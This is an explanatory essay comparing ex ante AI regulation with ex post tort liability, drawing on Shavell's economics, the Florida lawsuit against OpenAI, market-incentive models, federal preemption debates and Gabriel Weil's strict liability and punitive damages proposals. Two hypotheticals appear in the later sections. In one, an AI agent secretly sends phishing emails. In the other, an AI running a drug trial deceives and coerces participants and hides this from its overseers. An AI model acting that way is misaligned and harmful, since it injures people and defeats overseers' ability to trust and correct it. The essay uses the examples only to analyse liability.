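# AI Harms: Regulation in Advance or Liability After the Fact

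## Externalities, tort law and safety regulation: the basic terms

AI companies can harm people who never bought or used their products, and a society has two main ways to discourage this. Ex ante regulation sets requirements that a company must meet before any harm occurs, such as testing, audits, disclosure or approval of a release. Ex post liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened, and victims usually enforce it by suing. Economists and lawyers compared the two long before chatbots existed, using car crashes, drugs and factory smoke as examples, and most of their vocabulary also applies to AI.

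A lawsuit in Florida illustrates the terms. On April 17, 2025, Phoenix Ikner, a student at Florida State University, shot and killed two people on its campus. One of them was Tiru Chabba, a food service executive visiting on business. His widow, Vandana Joshi, is suing OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Her *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ikner talked with ChatGPT over several months, that it identified his guns from photographs and explained how to use them, and that nothing in the system alerted a human. OpenAI denies wrongdoing. Its spokesman said that ChatGPT gave factual answers available across public sources and did not encourage illegal activity (Martin, 2026, *The widow of a man killed in a Florida mass shooting is...*).

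Chabba was neither the user nor a party to any bargain between Ikner and OpenAI. If ChatGPT did contribute to his death, the death is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who carry it out or buy from it. Whether a harm falls on strangers or customers matters for policy. The Harvard economist Steven Shavell points out that customers who understand a product's risks will pay less for a riskier one, so the seller has a reason to make it safer even if nobody can sue. Shavell (2008), in the dictionary entry *liability for accidents*, adds that this incentive fails when customers misjudge the risk. Bystanders can't give the seller this incentive, because they aren't buying the product.

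OpenAI is the developer in this case because it trained the model. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. A deployer is a business or person that uses a developer's model, such as a bank that runs its customer service on one. OpenAI operated ChatGPT itself, so it was also the deployer. When the developer and deployer are separate companies, a victim may have two defendants, each with a reason to blame the other.

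Joshi lists precautions that she thinks OpenAI should have taken: human review of dangerous conversations, independent audits with enough time for testing, a pause in releases when tests turn up a problem. A legislature could have ordered any of these before Ikner ever opened the app. Joshi is asking a jury to decide afterwards that OpenAI should have adopted them. So the two instruments can demand exactly the same thing of a developer, and differ in who decides, when, and on what information. (There are other tools. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, also considers court orders to stop an activity and taxes equal to the harm it can be expected to cause, but observes that liability and regulation do most of the work in practice.)

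### The rules of liability

Tort law allows people to sue those who wrongfully harmed them. It contains several rules, and an advocate of "liability for AI" may mean any of them.

Negligence, the ordinary rule in accident cases, makes a defendant liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The court sets a standard, called due care, and compares the defendant's conduct with it. A defendant who met the standard owes nothing, however severe the injury.

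Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused whether or not it took reasonable care. Courts apply the rule mainly to especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The victim must still prove that the defendant caused the harm.

Product liability covers makers and sellers of defective products, and it is partly strict and partly fault-based. Joshi pleads that ChatGPT had a defective design and lacked adequate warnings. She invokes two tests for a defective design, whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect and whether its dangers outweighed its benefits. The second test is close to a test of whether the designer was careless. Most US states recognize strict claims over defective products, according to *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), a set of slides from George Mason University. However, product liability applies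 only if a court treats a chatbot as a product.

Punitive damages are damages above the victim's loss, which courts award to punish or deter. Economists see a use for them when injurers sometimes escape paying for the harm they cause. Suppose that each injury costs $1 million and victims can trace only one in four to the company responsible. If the company pays $1 million for each injury traced to it, its expected bill is $250,000 per injury, which is too low. If it pays $4 million, the expected bill matches the harm. In general, Shavell shows that damages of h/q restore the right incentive, where h is the harm and q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. According to News4JAX's *Family sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped Florida State shooter plan attack* (2026), Joshi seeks punitive damages on some of her claims. She also accuses OpenAI of shortening safety tests to release its models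 sooner.

### How much care, and how much activity

A well-known test for reasonable care compares the cost of a precaution, B, with the expected loss it prevents. If the precaution reduces the probability of an accident by P, and the accident would cause a loss of L, leaving it out is careless when B is less than P times L. Lawyers call this the Hand formula after Learned Hand, the American judge who stated a version of it in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose.

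Suppose a developer can spend $2 million (B) on extra safeguards that would cut the chance of a $500 million accident (L) from 3% to 2%, a reduction of one percentage point (P). The safeguards would avoid $5 million of expected harm, more than they cost, so a developer that skips them is negligent. If they had cost $6 million, skipping them would have been reasonable, and the victims of an accident would have borne their own losses.

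Joshi argues this way when she says that the potential harms from ChatGPT outweigh the burden of the precautions. Much of the dispute in such a case is over P. If Ikner could have learned the same facts from an ordinary web search, as OpenAI's spokesman implies, then a chatbot that refused to answer would have made the attack only slightly less likely. Joshi herself says the shotgun failed to fire and Ikner switched to a handgun, so the lessons on loading the shotgun may have made no difference. Public availability is a weaker reply to her complaint that no human reviewed the conversations, because a reviewer might have called the police. OpenAI has a different defense on that point. It asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it had no way of knowing the attacker's plans and no legal duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not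 Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

In the general version of the test, let x be spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, and h the harm. The socially best level of spending, x\*, minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both care and harm, so its own expected costs are x + p(x)h and it picks x\*. Under negligence, if the court sets due care at x\*, the injurer will not spend more, because x\* already frees it from liability, and it will not spend less, because then it would have to pay for the harm as well. In this simple model, both rules therefore lead the injurer to spend x\* on care.

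Negligence and strict liability differ in their effect on how much of an activity takes place. If the developer buys the $2 million of safeguards, a 2% chance of a $500 million accident remains, which is $10 million of expected harm. In this example, the release would earn $7 million before these costs. Under negligence, the developer has taken due care, expects to pay no damages, and goes ahead for a gain of $5 million. Under strict liability, it also expects to pay $10 million in damages, so the release would lose $5 million and it holds back. If $7 million is the whole benefit to society (for research with wide spillovers it may not be), holding back is the right decision. A court applying negligence would not consider whether the developer should have released the model, only whether it did so carefully.

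*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) sets out this argument formally. If b(z) is the benefit from doing z units of an activity, the activity should expand until the benefit of one more unit, b′(z), equals x\* + p(x\*)h, where x\* is the cost of due care and p(x\*)h is the expected harm that remains despite it. Strict liability leads the injurer to that point. Under negligence, the injurer continues until b′(z) equals x\* alone, ignoring the remaining harm. That harm is small for activities that care makes nearly safe and large for those that stay dangerous. For AI, the level of activity would include how many models a company trains, how soon it releases them and to how many people.

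The same weakness affects any part of a firm's conduct that a court cannot easily observe or judge. Shavell gives the example of research and development, which is a particular problem for AI because much of what might make a model safer is research that nobody has done yet. A court can fault a developer for leaving out a known filter, but it will struggle to say how much the developer should have spent looking for a better one. Negligence also generally requires judges to determine both the best level of care and what the defendant actually did, while strict liability requires them only to identify the cause and measure the harm. When courts make mistakes about care, some firms will overspend on precautions to avoid being found negligent.

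### When to prefer liability and when regulation

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, argued that the choice between lawsuits and regulation depends on four things: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay, whether anyone will sue, and what each system costs to run.

The case for liability is stronger when the people who run an activity understand it better than a public authority does. A firm that expects to pay for harm will use what it knows to choose its precautions, and no official has to work out the right ones. If the authority knows more, perhaps because it collects accident reports from a whole industry, it can order the right precautions. Strict liability makes the fullest use of what firms know. In a negligence case, a judge has to decide what the firm should have done, and so needs much of the same information as a regulator.

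Firms' limited ability to pay is a reason to favor regulation over liability. Firms often cause harm larger than everything they own, and a firm with $100,000 in assets has no more to lose from a $1 million judgment than from a $100,000 one. The judgment-proof problem is that a party has a weak incentive to take care when its assets and insurance are smaller than the harm it could cause. A safety rule requires the precaution itself and can apply to poor firms as well as rich ones.

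The case for regulation is also stronger when victims are unlikely to sue. They may not know that anyone harmed them, may be unable to tell who did, or may have lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. If a swindler uses a model to take $200 from each of 100,000 people, the total loss is $20 million, but hardly any victims would hire a lawyer over $200. Class actions and punitive damages correct for some of this, but not where nobody can identify the cause.

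Administrative cost mostly favors liability, because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must check the careful and the careless alike. Shavell's *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* develops this point and adds that courts can therefore examine conduct in more detail than regulators do. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, from a 1994 National Academy of Engineering volume, infers from the same cost difference that tort law suits very unlikely accidents. But lawsuits are expensive once they begin. By the estimates Shavell cites, the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, litigants' time and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

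Shavell thought that actual practice broadly fits these four considerations, since societies leave the typical accident mainly to tort law and regulate serious hazards to health and the environment. AI is harder to place. Developers probably know more about their own models than any official does, and a disaster may be very unlikely in a given year, both of which favor liability. But a disaster could cause more damage than the developer could pay for, or leave no trace of which model was involved, and these possibilities favor regulation.

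### Three kinds of harm

It helps to separate harms by size. Individual injuries affect one person or a small group, as in the Florida case. Courts already have many such cases. Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* that OpenAI faced more than 50 such suits by September 2026, including 30 new ones over a school massacre in Tumbler Ridge.

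Large but compensable accidents might cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but the responsible company and its insurers could still pay. An example would be an AI agent that knocked out a hospital chain's computers for a week. Whether an accident is compensable depends on the defendant. The $500 million loss in the example above would bankrupt most deployers, but it is small compared with OpenAI's valuation, which Joshi puts at $852 billion as of March 2026. However, a valuation is investors' estimate of what a company is worth, not cash it can pay out, and it could collapse on the day of the accident.

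Catastrophes are harms that exceed any firm's assets. Suppose someone used a model to help create a pathogen that killed a million people. Even at $5 million a death, the loss would be $5 trillion, nearly six times OpenAI's valuation, and a court could not collect that much.

Few people want only regulation or only liability. A law that required audits would not by itself stop Joshi from suing, and someone who relies mainly on lawsuits can welcome a disclosure rule because it gives plaintiffs evidence. Economists have also modeled the two in combination. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* describes courts in fields such as medical malpractice and toxic exposure becoming "little regulatory agencies". The dispute is about which instrument to rely on more, and about timing. Liability also acts in advance when it works, since a developer that expects to pay damages for harm takes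 care to prevent it. Those who want rules now doubt that this threat is strong enough for the largest harms. Others would wait because they doubt that lawmakers can yet tell which precautions to require.

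## The case that markets and existing law are enough

Most opponents of new AI rules accept that AI will injure some people. They argue that companies already have good reasons to prevent this, because customers avoid unsafe products and courts make careless firms pay. They think writing rules now would add costs without preventing much harm. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls his version of this view "permissionless innovation". Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* describes it as an approach in which the government enforces existing laws and otherwise helps industry regulate itself through voluntary standards. Thierer makes an exception for technologies that pose a concrete, near-term threat, according to the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI*.

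These opponents disagree about lawsuits. Some want tort law to keep its full strength. Dean Ball (2025) calls the tort tradition "better suited than static regulations or licensure" for governing AI in a draft federal statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*. Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, argues that negligence is general and flexible enough to handle models that can do almost anything. Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, finds the traditional doctrines "extremely relevant, apt, and applicable today", and City Journal's *An Old-School Solution to the New Problems of AI* (2026) calls the tort system "well equipped" to govern AI.

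Others want to limit liability too. R Street Institute's *America's Litigation Addiction Threatens Its AI Leadership* says American courts impose a "litigation tax" on society. It accepts liability where a defective system causes a tangible injury, but not "broad exposure for every controversial algorithmic output". Ball has also sketched a smaller role for tort law. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, AI agents would negotiate contracts dividing the risk between a developer and its business customers, and developers that take part would get a shield against tort claims.

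### What business customers pay for

A company that runs its customer service on a chatbot loses customers and may pay fines when the chatbot misbehaves, so it should be willing to pay extra for a safer one. Nikita Tsoy (2026) worked this idea out mathematically in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*.

In Tsoy's game, one provider sells access to an AI model to several firms that compete for the same consumers. His example is a group of travel agencies whose chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agencies bear the losses from such accidents, through penalties or damage to their reputations, and in the basic version the provider bears none. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety. Each firm then bargains with it over the access fee, adds its own safety training, and finally decides how much to sell.

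A firm's cost per unit sold is c = a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where n is the amount of safety data the provider trains on and k is the amount the firm adds. The exponent ρ, between 0 and 1, discounts the provider's data because it fits the firm's task less well, and β sets how fast accidents fall as data accumulates. The term b is the accident cost that more data can remove, and a is all other costs, including those of accidents that no amount of data would prevent.

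The provider earns more from a safer model because the fee depends on what the model is worth to the firm. Suppose better training would save each of ten agencies $100,000 of safety work, and the provider has enough bargaining power to capture 40% of any gain. It would collect an extra $400,000 in subscription fees, so it has a reason to improve the model even though nobody can sue it. But it would turn down the improvement if it cost $600,000, even though the agencies would save $1 million in total. The agencies would pay for it as a group, but each bargains alone. Tsoy therefore finds that the provider may invest too little even by the industry's own standard.

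Each firm adds to the provider's safety work until the total reaches a target, K = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β)), where λ is the price of a unit of safety data and A measures how much profit the firm loses when its costs rise. Until the provider's own contribution exceeds K, the provider's spending only replaces the firms' spending, and total safety stays the same.

Competition among the firms raises A. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes sales from its rivals, which benefits that firm but not the industry. With five firms, β = 1 and moderately interchangeable products (γ = 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1), Tsoy's formulas put A about 53% above the level that would maximize the industry's combined profit, but still 3% below the level that would be best if consumers' gains were also counted.

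But adding competitors doesn't necessarily add safety. With the same numbers, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from lower costs. With very many firms, the provider takes over the work, since a single safer model serves all of them.

Tsoy also examines what happens if a government sets a minimum safety level for the firms' products and audits them. If the minimum is below K, nothing changes. If it is higher, the firms have to reach it and the provider spends at least as much on safety as before. A minimum for the provider's model never lowers total safety, though a low one only moves safety work from the firms to the provider. That shift can still raise the industry's profits, because the provider was spending too little on safety. If either standard is too strict, firms stop using AI or the provider leaves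 the market.

Fines raise b, which increases safety and reduces profits. Subsidies increase both safety and profits but cost public money, and they have to go to the firms while they are still adding safety data, then to the provider once it does all of that work. Tsoy assumes throughout that the government enforces its rules perfectly. Even so, his results weaken the claim that markets need no help, because they show real market incentives for safety but also that a moderate standard could leave the industry itself better off.

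### Harm to strangers

Tsoy's game leaves out harm to outsiders, people who are neither buyers nor sellers. The firms respond to b, which includes only what accidents cost the firms. In an appendix, Tsoy adds harm to consumers that fines do not cover, but not harm to outsiders. An outsider's injury would count only if a lawsuit, a fine or a scandal made a firm pay for it. Suppose half the preventable cost of accidents falls on outsiders who are never compensated. With β = 1, the target K varies with the square root of b, so the firms would aim for about 71% of the safety they would choose if they paid the whole cost. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks.

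In *The case for AI liability*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025) centers his reply to the market argument on third parties, who, unlike users, "have no market leverage to demand safer design or operation". Markets do protect third parties incidentally when the same precaution protects the customer, as when a company pays for an agent that hackers can't hijack. But the two interests sometimes conflict, since someone planning a fraud would prefer the model with fewer safeguards.

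Contracts have the same gap. Ball suggests that the contracts in his scheme could provide for compensating third parties, and that lawmakers could set minimum terms, but a pedestrian takes no part in negotiating them. A reader of Hyperdimensional objected that if a careless developer hurts a stranger and tort law does not apply, the stranger bears the loss. The reader wrote that this is also a policy choice, and that it puts the loss on the less blameworthy party. Ball limits the scheme to harms short of catastrophe, because in his view liability "only weakly incentivizes" companies to guard against extreme risks.

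Reputation might fill some of the gap. Customers may abandon a company whose product killed a bystander, even if it always served them well, and investors who expect them to leave will sell their shares. But the share price falls only to the extent that investors expect lost sales, damages or new rules. If customers stay and victims can't sue, even a serious harm may barely affect the price.

People also have to find out what happened. According to R Street's essay, market discipline needs "transparent information, clear baselines, and rapid feedback loops". The essay recommends incident reporting, and testing and documentation for risky uses, preferably through standards that industry helps to write. A company with a bad record has little reason to volunteer it. Kevin Frazier, a skeptic of most AI regulation, acknowledges in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (2026)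 that developers lack a clear business interest in disclosing some facts about training that good governance probably needs. Ball goes further and proposes a light rule in advance. His draft statute would require any developer that spends $1 billion on AI research over three years to publish a safety framework, with conditions for halting training or a release.

### Whether negligence law already covers AI

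Existing tort law may protect strangers even if markets neglect them. Legislatures don't have to extend negligence law to AI, because tort law covers any conduct that a statute does not exempt. Ball calls it an "ambient legal phenomenon". In remarks that Ball quotes, Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, predicted that the real problem for powerful AI "will be in the courts", since no society will accept "AI did that" as an excuse.

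Ramakrishnan gives another reason to prefer negligence to strict liability. Under strict liability, a developer pays for all the harm it causes but doesn't receive all the benefits, many of which go to people who never pay it. The developer might therefore hold back a model that is good for society overall. Under negligence, a court can take those benefits into account when judging whether the developer took reasonable care.

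In practice, software companies have rarely had to pay. Ball describes a "liability wall": most tort claims concern physical harm, nobody has settled what careful programming consists of, and users sign away their rights in the terms of service. He sees signs that the wall is weakening. Apple paid hundreds of millions of dollars in settlements and fines over iPhone battery software, and Snap had to answer in court for a filter that displayed a user's speed and was linked to serious car crashes. Strangers have not signed any terms of service, so existing law may protect them better than it protects customers.

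Weil objects that courts ask narrow questions about care. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have done. He expects that in AI cases they will likewise ask whether the company followed established safety practices, without asking whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making it safe. Shavell identified the same weakness in negligence.

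R Street complains that lawsuits are slow and wasteful. By its figures, 70 to 80 cents of every dollar in the tort system goes to lawyers and overhead, or $2.33 to $4 for every dollar that reaches a victim. That is well above the estimate of a dollar or more that Shavell cites. When several companies have trained, adapted and deployed a model, a court also has to work out which of them was at fault. But R Street also complains that arbitration clauses, limits on who may sue and obstacles to class actions will keep many people with AI injuries out of court, which would make existing law weaker than the people who rely on it think.

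### What lawmakers know, and what their rules cost

Legislators in Utah and Washington want companies that offer AI companions to remind users, in some cases every hour, that they are using one. Frazier calls this a rule without evidence, because nobody knows whether the reminders work and users may learn to ignore warnings altogether. Many such laws, he adds, provide little money to measure their effects, have no expiry date, and use definitions that may not fit next year's models. He quotes Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, who shares the worry: "It is just very easy to set rules about the wrong things".

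An article in the National Law Review adds that many states lack the institutional capacity to design and enforce complex technology laws. Winter and Bullock also expect AI to be even harder to regulate than earlier new technologies. To show how badly forecasts can go wrong, they cite more than a decade of predictions that solar power's growth would level off.

This argument is strong against rules that prescribe a particular remedy, but weaker against rules that make a company publish its own safety plan or report accidents, because officials can write those without knowing which precautions work. The argument also applies to judges, who need much of the same information to decide a negligence case. But judges can examine a past accident and the company's documents, while an agency has to predict the accident.

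A separate objection is that compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing, lawyers and paperwork cost $2 million a year whatever a company's size, they take 20% of the revenue of a startup earning $10 million and 0.02% of the revenue of a developer earning $10 billion. Thierer told a House subcommittee in 2025 that state rules burden small businesses disproportionately, according to R Street Institute's *AI laws could stifle innovation, but broad preemption would be ‘reckless’*. Lawmakers have responded with exemptions. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, the two main state laws on frontier developers, apply their main duties to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Frazier reports that startups dispute whether this spares them. Litigation also favors large firms. According to R Street, only companies with big legal teams can survive years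 of it.

(The claim that liability itself would stop useful inventions belongs to the evidence on innovation. Reason quotes Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, who says that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, exists because researchers could release imperfect models. The magazine fears that strict liability would have discouraged such work. But strict liability charges a developer for harm, and a program that harmed nobody would owe nothing beyond the cost of defending bad claims.)

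The last argument is that the law should govern what people do with AI and leave model development alone. Fraud, for example, is already illegal whether or not someone uses a chatbot to commit it. The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to apply existing statutes and Congress to block conflicting state laws on how companies design and train models. Ball cites historical precedent in Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed Part II*, writing that America eliminated or sharply limited the tort liability of railroads, telecommunications, electricity and internet providers for other people's misuse of their services.

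Regulating uses works well when the user makes the decision, understands the risk and can pay. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race is a good target, whatever software it uses. Regulating uses works less well when the user is a criminal with no assets, or when the dangerous behavior comes from the model and the user did not know about it. Only the developer can take the precautions Weil lists, such as choosing a different system architecture or running more tests before release.

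### Frazier and Weil on state law

In the online magazine *AI Frontiers* in June 2025, Frazier and Weil debated who should make the rules for AI. A federal judge had recently let a wrongful-death suit proceed against Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, and the House of Representatives had passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. In *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, Frazier (2025) called such suits warranted but thought it premature to rely on tort law as the main control on AI. He argued that judges without technical expertise could steer the technology in ways nobody intended. He thought state legislatures were no better placed, and that developers would need more lawyers with every new state law. He wanted Congress to set clear rules.

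Weil read this as support for the moratorium, though Frazier describes the moratorium without plainly endorsing it. Weil agreed that governments know little about AI risk but drew the opposite conclusion. People have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can pass a strict safety rule. Liability requires no such agreement, because developers pay only for the damage their models do.

They also disagreed about a Rhode Island bill that Weil had helped design. Suppose a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, and the agent secretly sends phishing emails and steals people's identities, which the user could not have foreseen. Under current law, the victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take, which may be impossible. Under the bill, they would instead have to show that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done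 it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. In that case, Weil says, "the buck should stop with the model developer". If the tort depends on intent, the court would presume that the AI had the same intent the court would infer from similar conduct by a human, and the developer could try to rebut that. Frazier objected that a developer could be liable even after taking considerable care. Weil intends this, because otherwise the innocent victims bear the loss.

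Weil replied that strict liability avoids the problem of a patchwork of state laws "entirely", since it gives a company no state-specific procedures to follow. That overstates the point, because states could still differ on which models they cover, what proof of causation they accept and how much a victim can recover. But those differences would affect how much a company pays, not how many tests it must run, as fifty sets of testing rules could. Weil also sees merit in a federal liability law, but he opposes removing state law in the hope that Congress will replace it, given its record on technology.

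### Federal preemption

Supporters of preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, point to the number of state proposals. *1,000 AI Bills* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) counted almost eight new AI bills a day in the first months of 2025, though that figure includes federal bills. The ten-year moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that single out AI. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) maintained that victims would keep their common-law remedies and that general consumer and civil rights laws would still apply. But according to an analysis on the Senate Commerce Committee website, "regulating" in such language includes the common law and product liability claims, so victims of automated systems would have "no recourse" against the developers. If that reading is correct, a moratorium would remove the law that its defenders offer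 as the alternative to regulation.

The moratorium failed in Congress. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption*, from the Center for American Progress, reports that House Republican leaders considered another attempt in November 2025. The next month President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that federal law impliedly preempts laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict with a federal scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replies that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

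Colorado replaced its act with a milder law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits against the original act. Thierer testified at the congressional hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that the state's own governor, Jared Polis, had endorsed the idea of a moratorium.

The leading bill now combines preemption with new federal rules, so its sponsors accept the complaint about a patchwork but not the claim that existing law is enough. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft in June that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act, which Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) traces to a broader package called the Great American AI Act. Frontier developers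 would face audits, incident reporting and risk-management duties that vary with their size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). States could not impose new obligations on developers for risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. They would keep their rules for deployers and users and their generally applicable laws, which should include negligence.

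No preemption statute had passed by the end of November 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive, though a federal standard may follow. Trahan now wants what she calls "floor preemption", in which a federal law overrides state laws only if they are less protective. Until courts decided which laws were more protective, developers would face some of the uncertainty that supporters of preemption want to end.

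## The case for strict liability as the main instrument

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, shares the skeptics' doubts about how much lawmakers know, but he thinks current tort law is too weak to replace rules. He wants developers to pay for the harm their models cause even if they were careful and, after some accidents, to pay also for the catastrophe that might have happened instead. He has argued for this since 2024, and Harvard College (2026) announced a talk in which he would still defend liability as "the central pillar of AI governance".

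### From the externality to strict liability

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) treats AI risk as an externality that a government could make developers pay for through a tax or damages. Weil prefers a tax for climate change, because economists can estimate the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power plant. He thinks damages suit AI better, because a tax would require guessing how much risk each training run adds, whereas victims can often trace an actual injury to a system and its developer. Such tracing is more plausible for a model on the developer's own servers, which can keep records of its use, than for one that anyone can download.

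Negligence would leave victims bearing much of this risk. Suppose OpenAI runs all the standard tests on a new model, and a criminal then bypasses its safeguards to run an enormous internet scam. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, expects that OpenAI would owe the victims nothing, even if its engineers knew that the safeguards were unlikely to hold. For some dangerous behavior, no precaution exists yet, so a plaintiff could not fault the developer for omitting one. The responsible choice may then be to wait for better safety techniques, and strict liability gives a developer more reason to wait.

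Companies are strictly liable for blasting accidents under a doctrine that covers all "abnormally dangerous" activities, uncommon ones that carry a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Weil argues that frontier AI development qualifies. It is uncommon because few companies can afford the computing power. As for the risk, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Judges could accept this argument case by case, but Weil would rather have legislatures write it into law, so that developers know the rule before the first accident.

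Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that courts would agree. They have generally applied the doctrine to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them. In a 1985 case about a gun maker, an Oregon court required that the danger come from the activity itself, not from someone's misuse of the product. Building powerful models will also stop being uncommon as more companies learn to do it. Weil partly answers the gun comparison by arguing that nobody can make a gun that works for home defense but not for murder, whereas a developer can build safeguards into a model. That argument might persuade a legislature to treat AI and guns differently, but it is less useful to a judge who has to follow the older cases.

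### Charging for catastrophes that have not happened

Strict liability alone does not deal with the largest harms. In 2024 Anthropic told California lawmakers that it preferred making companies answer for actual catastrophes to enforcing rules beforehand. Weil replied that nobody can sue after human extinction, and that even a smaller catastrophe could leave the developer unable to pay the damages. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages earlier, in "near miss" cases, where a model has done harm that the company can pay for but that could easily have been far greater.

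In Weil's example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in total. The jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Weil would divide that $2 billion among the participants as punitive damages, giving each $20 million on top of the $100,000 for the harm they suffered.

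This example leaves out the chance that the trial would have caused no accident. If such an accident had only a 10% probability, the company's expected payment before the trial was a tenth of the $2 billion, far less than the risk it created. To make the company bear the whole risk, the court has to divide the expected cost of the catastrophe by the probability of the accident, as in Shavell's formula h/q.

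Suppose a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. If related accidents that the company could pay for have a probability of 2% a year, each must carry $50 billion in punitive damages, because 2% of $50 billion is $1 billion. The amount depends heavily on how common the smaller accidents are:

| Yearly chance of a related accident | Accidents per catastrophe | Punitive damages per accident |
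|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $10 billion |
| 2% | 200 | $50 billion |
| 0.1% | 10 | $1 trillion |

Weil accepts this limit. He says that if there are 1,000 warning accidents for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss, but if there are only ten, the damages are unlikely to deter the most extreme risks. A $1 trillion award would exceed OpenAI's valuation.

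Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm from catastrophes too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages, and CT is the total compensable harm expected from the developer's conduct. The last fraction concerns shared causes and can be set at 1 for now. If the accident has a 2% probability and would do $10 million of damage, CT is $200,000. The victims' combined CP is $10 million, or 50 times CT, so together they receive 50 times N, the $50 billion above.

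But Weil also suggests that a jury could estimate CT from the harm the system has actually done. CT would then be $10 million, and the victims would receive only $1 billion. Beforehand, the developer would have expected to pay 2% of that, or $20 million, for a risk worth $1 billion. A statute based on his formula would have to define CT as the harm expected beforehand.

### Obstacles to the punitive damages

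The US Constitution may rule out awards of this size. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court wrote that few punitive awards well above a single-digit multiple of the compensatory damages would satisfy due process. The ratio in Weil's drug trial is 200 to 1. Punitive damages of $50 billion for a $10 million accident would be 5,000 to 1, while a ratio of 9 to 1 would allow $90 million.

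Some precedent supports Weil. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court let stand a $10 million punitive award on $19,000 of actual damages, partly because the defendant's scheme could have caused a much larger loss. But that potential loss was in the millions, not trillions, and would have fallen largely on the plaintiff. *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) forbids juries to use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of an AI catastrophe would be outside it. Ordinary punitive damages law also requires malice or recklessness, as Weil concedes in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. A legislature could remove that requirement, but not the constitutional limits on punitive damages.

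The award also makes sense only if the accident and the catastrophe have a common cause. A system that deceives its overseers to fill a drug trial might also deceive them when the stakes are higher, but a chatbot that misstates the dose of a medicine is poor evidence about engineered viruses. Weil tries to account for this with EP, the elasticity of the catastrophe risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophe risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophe risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

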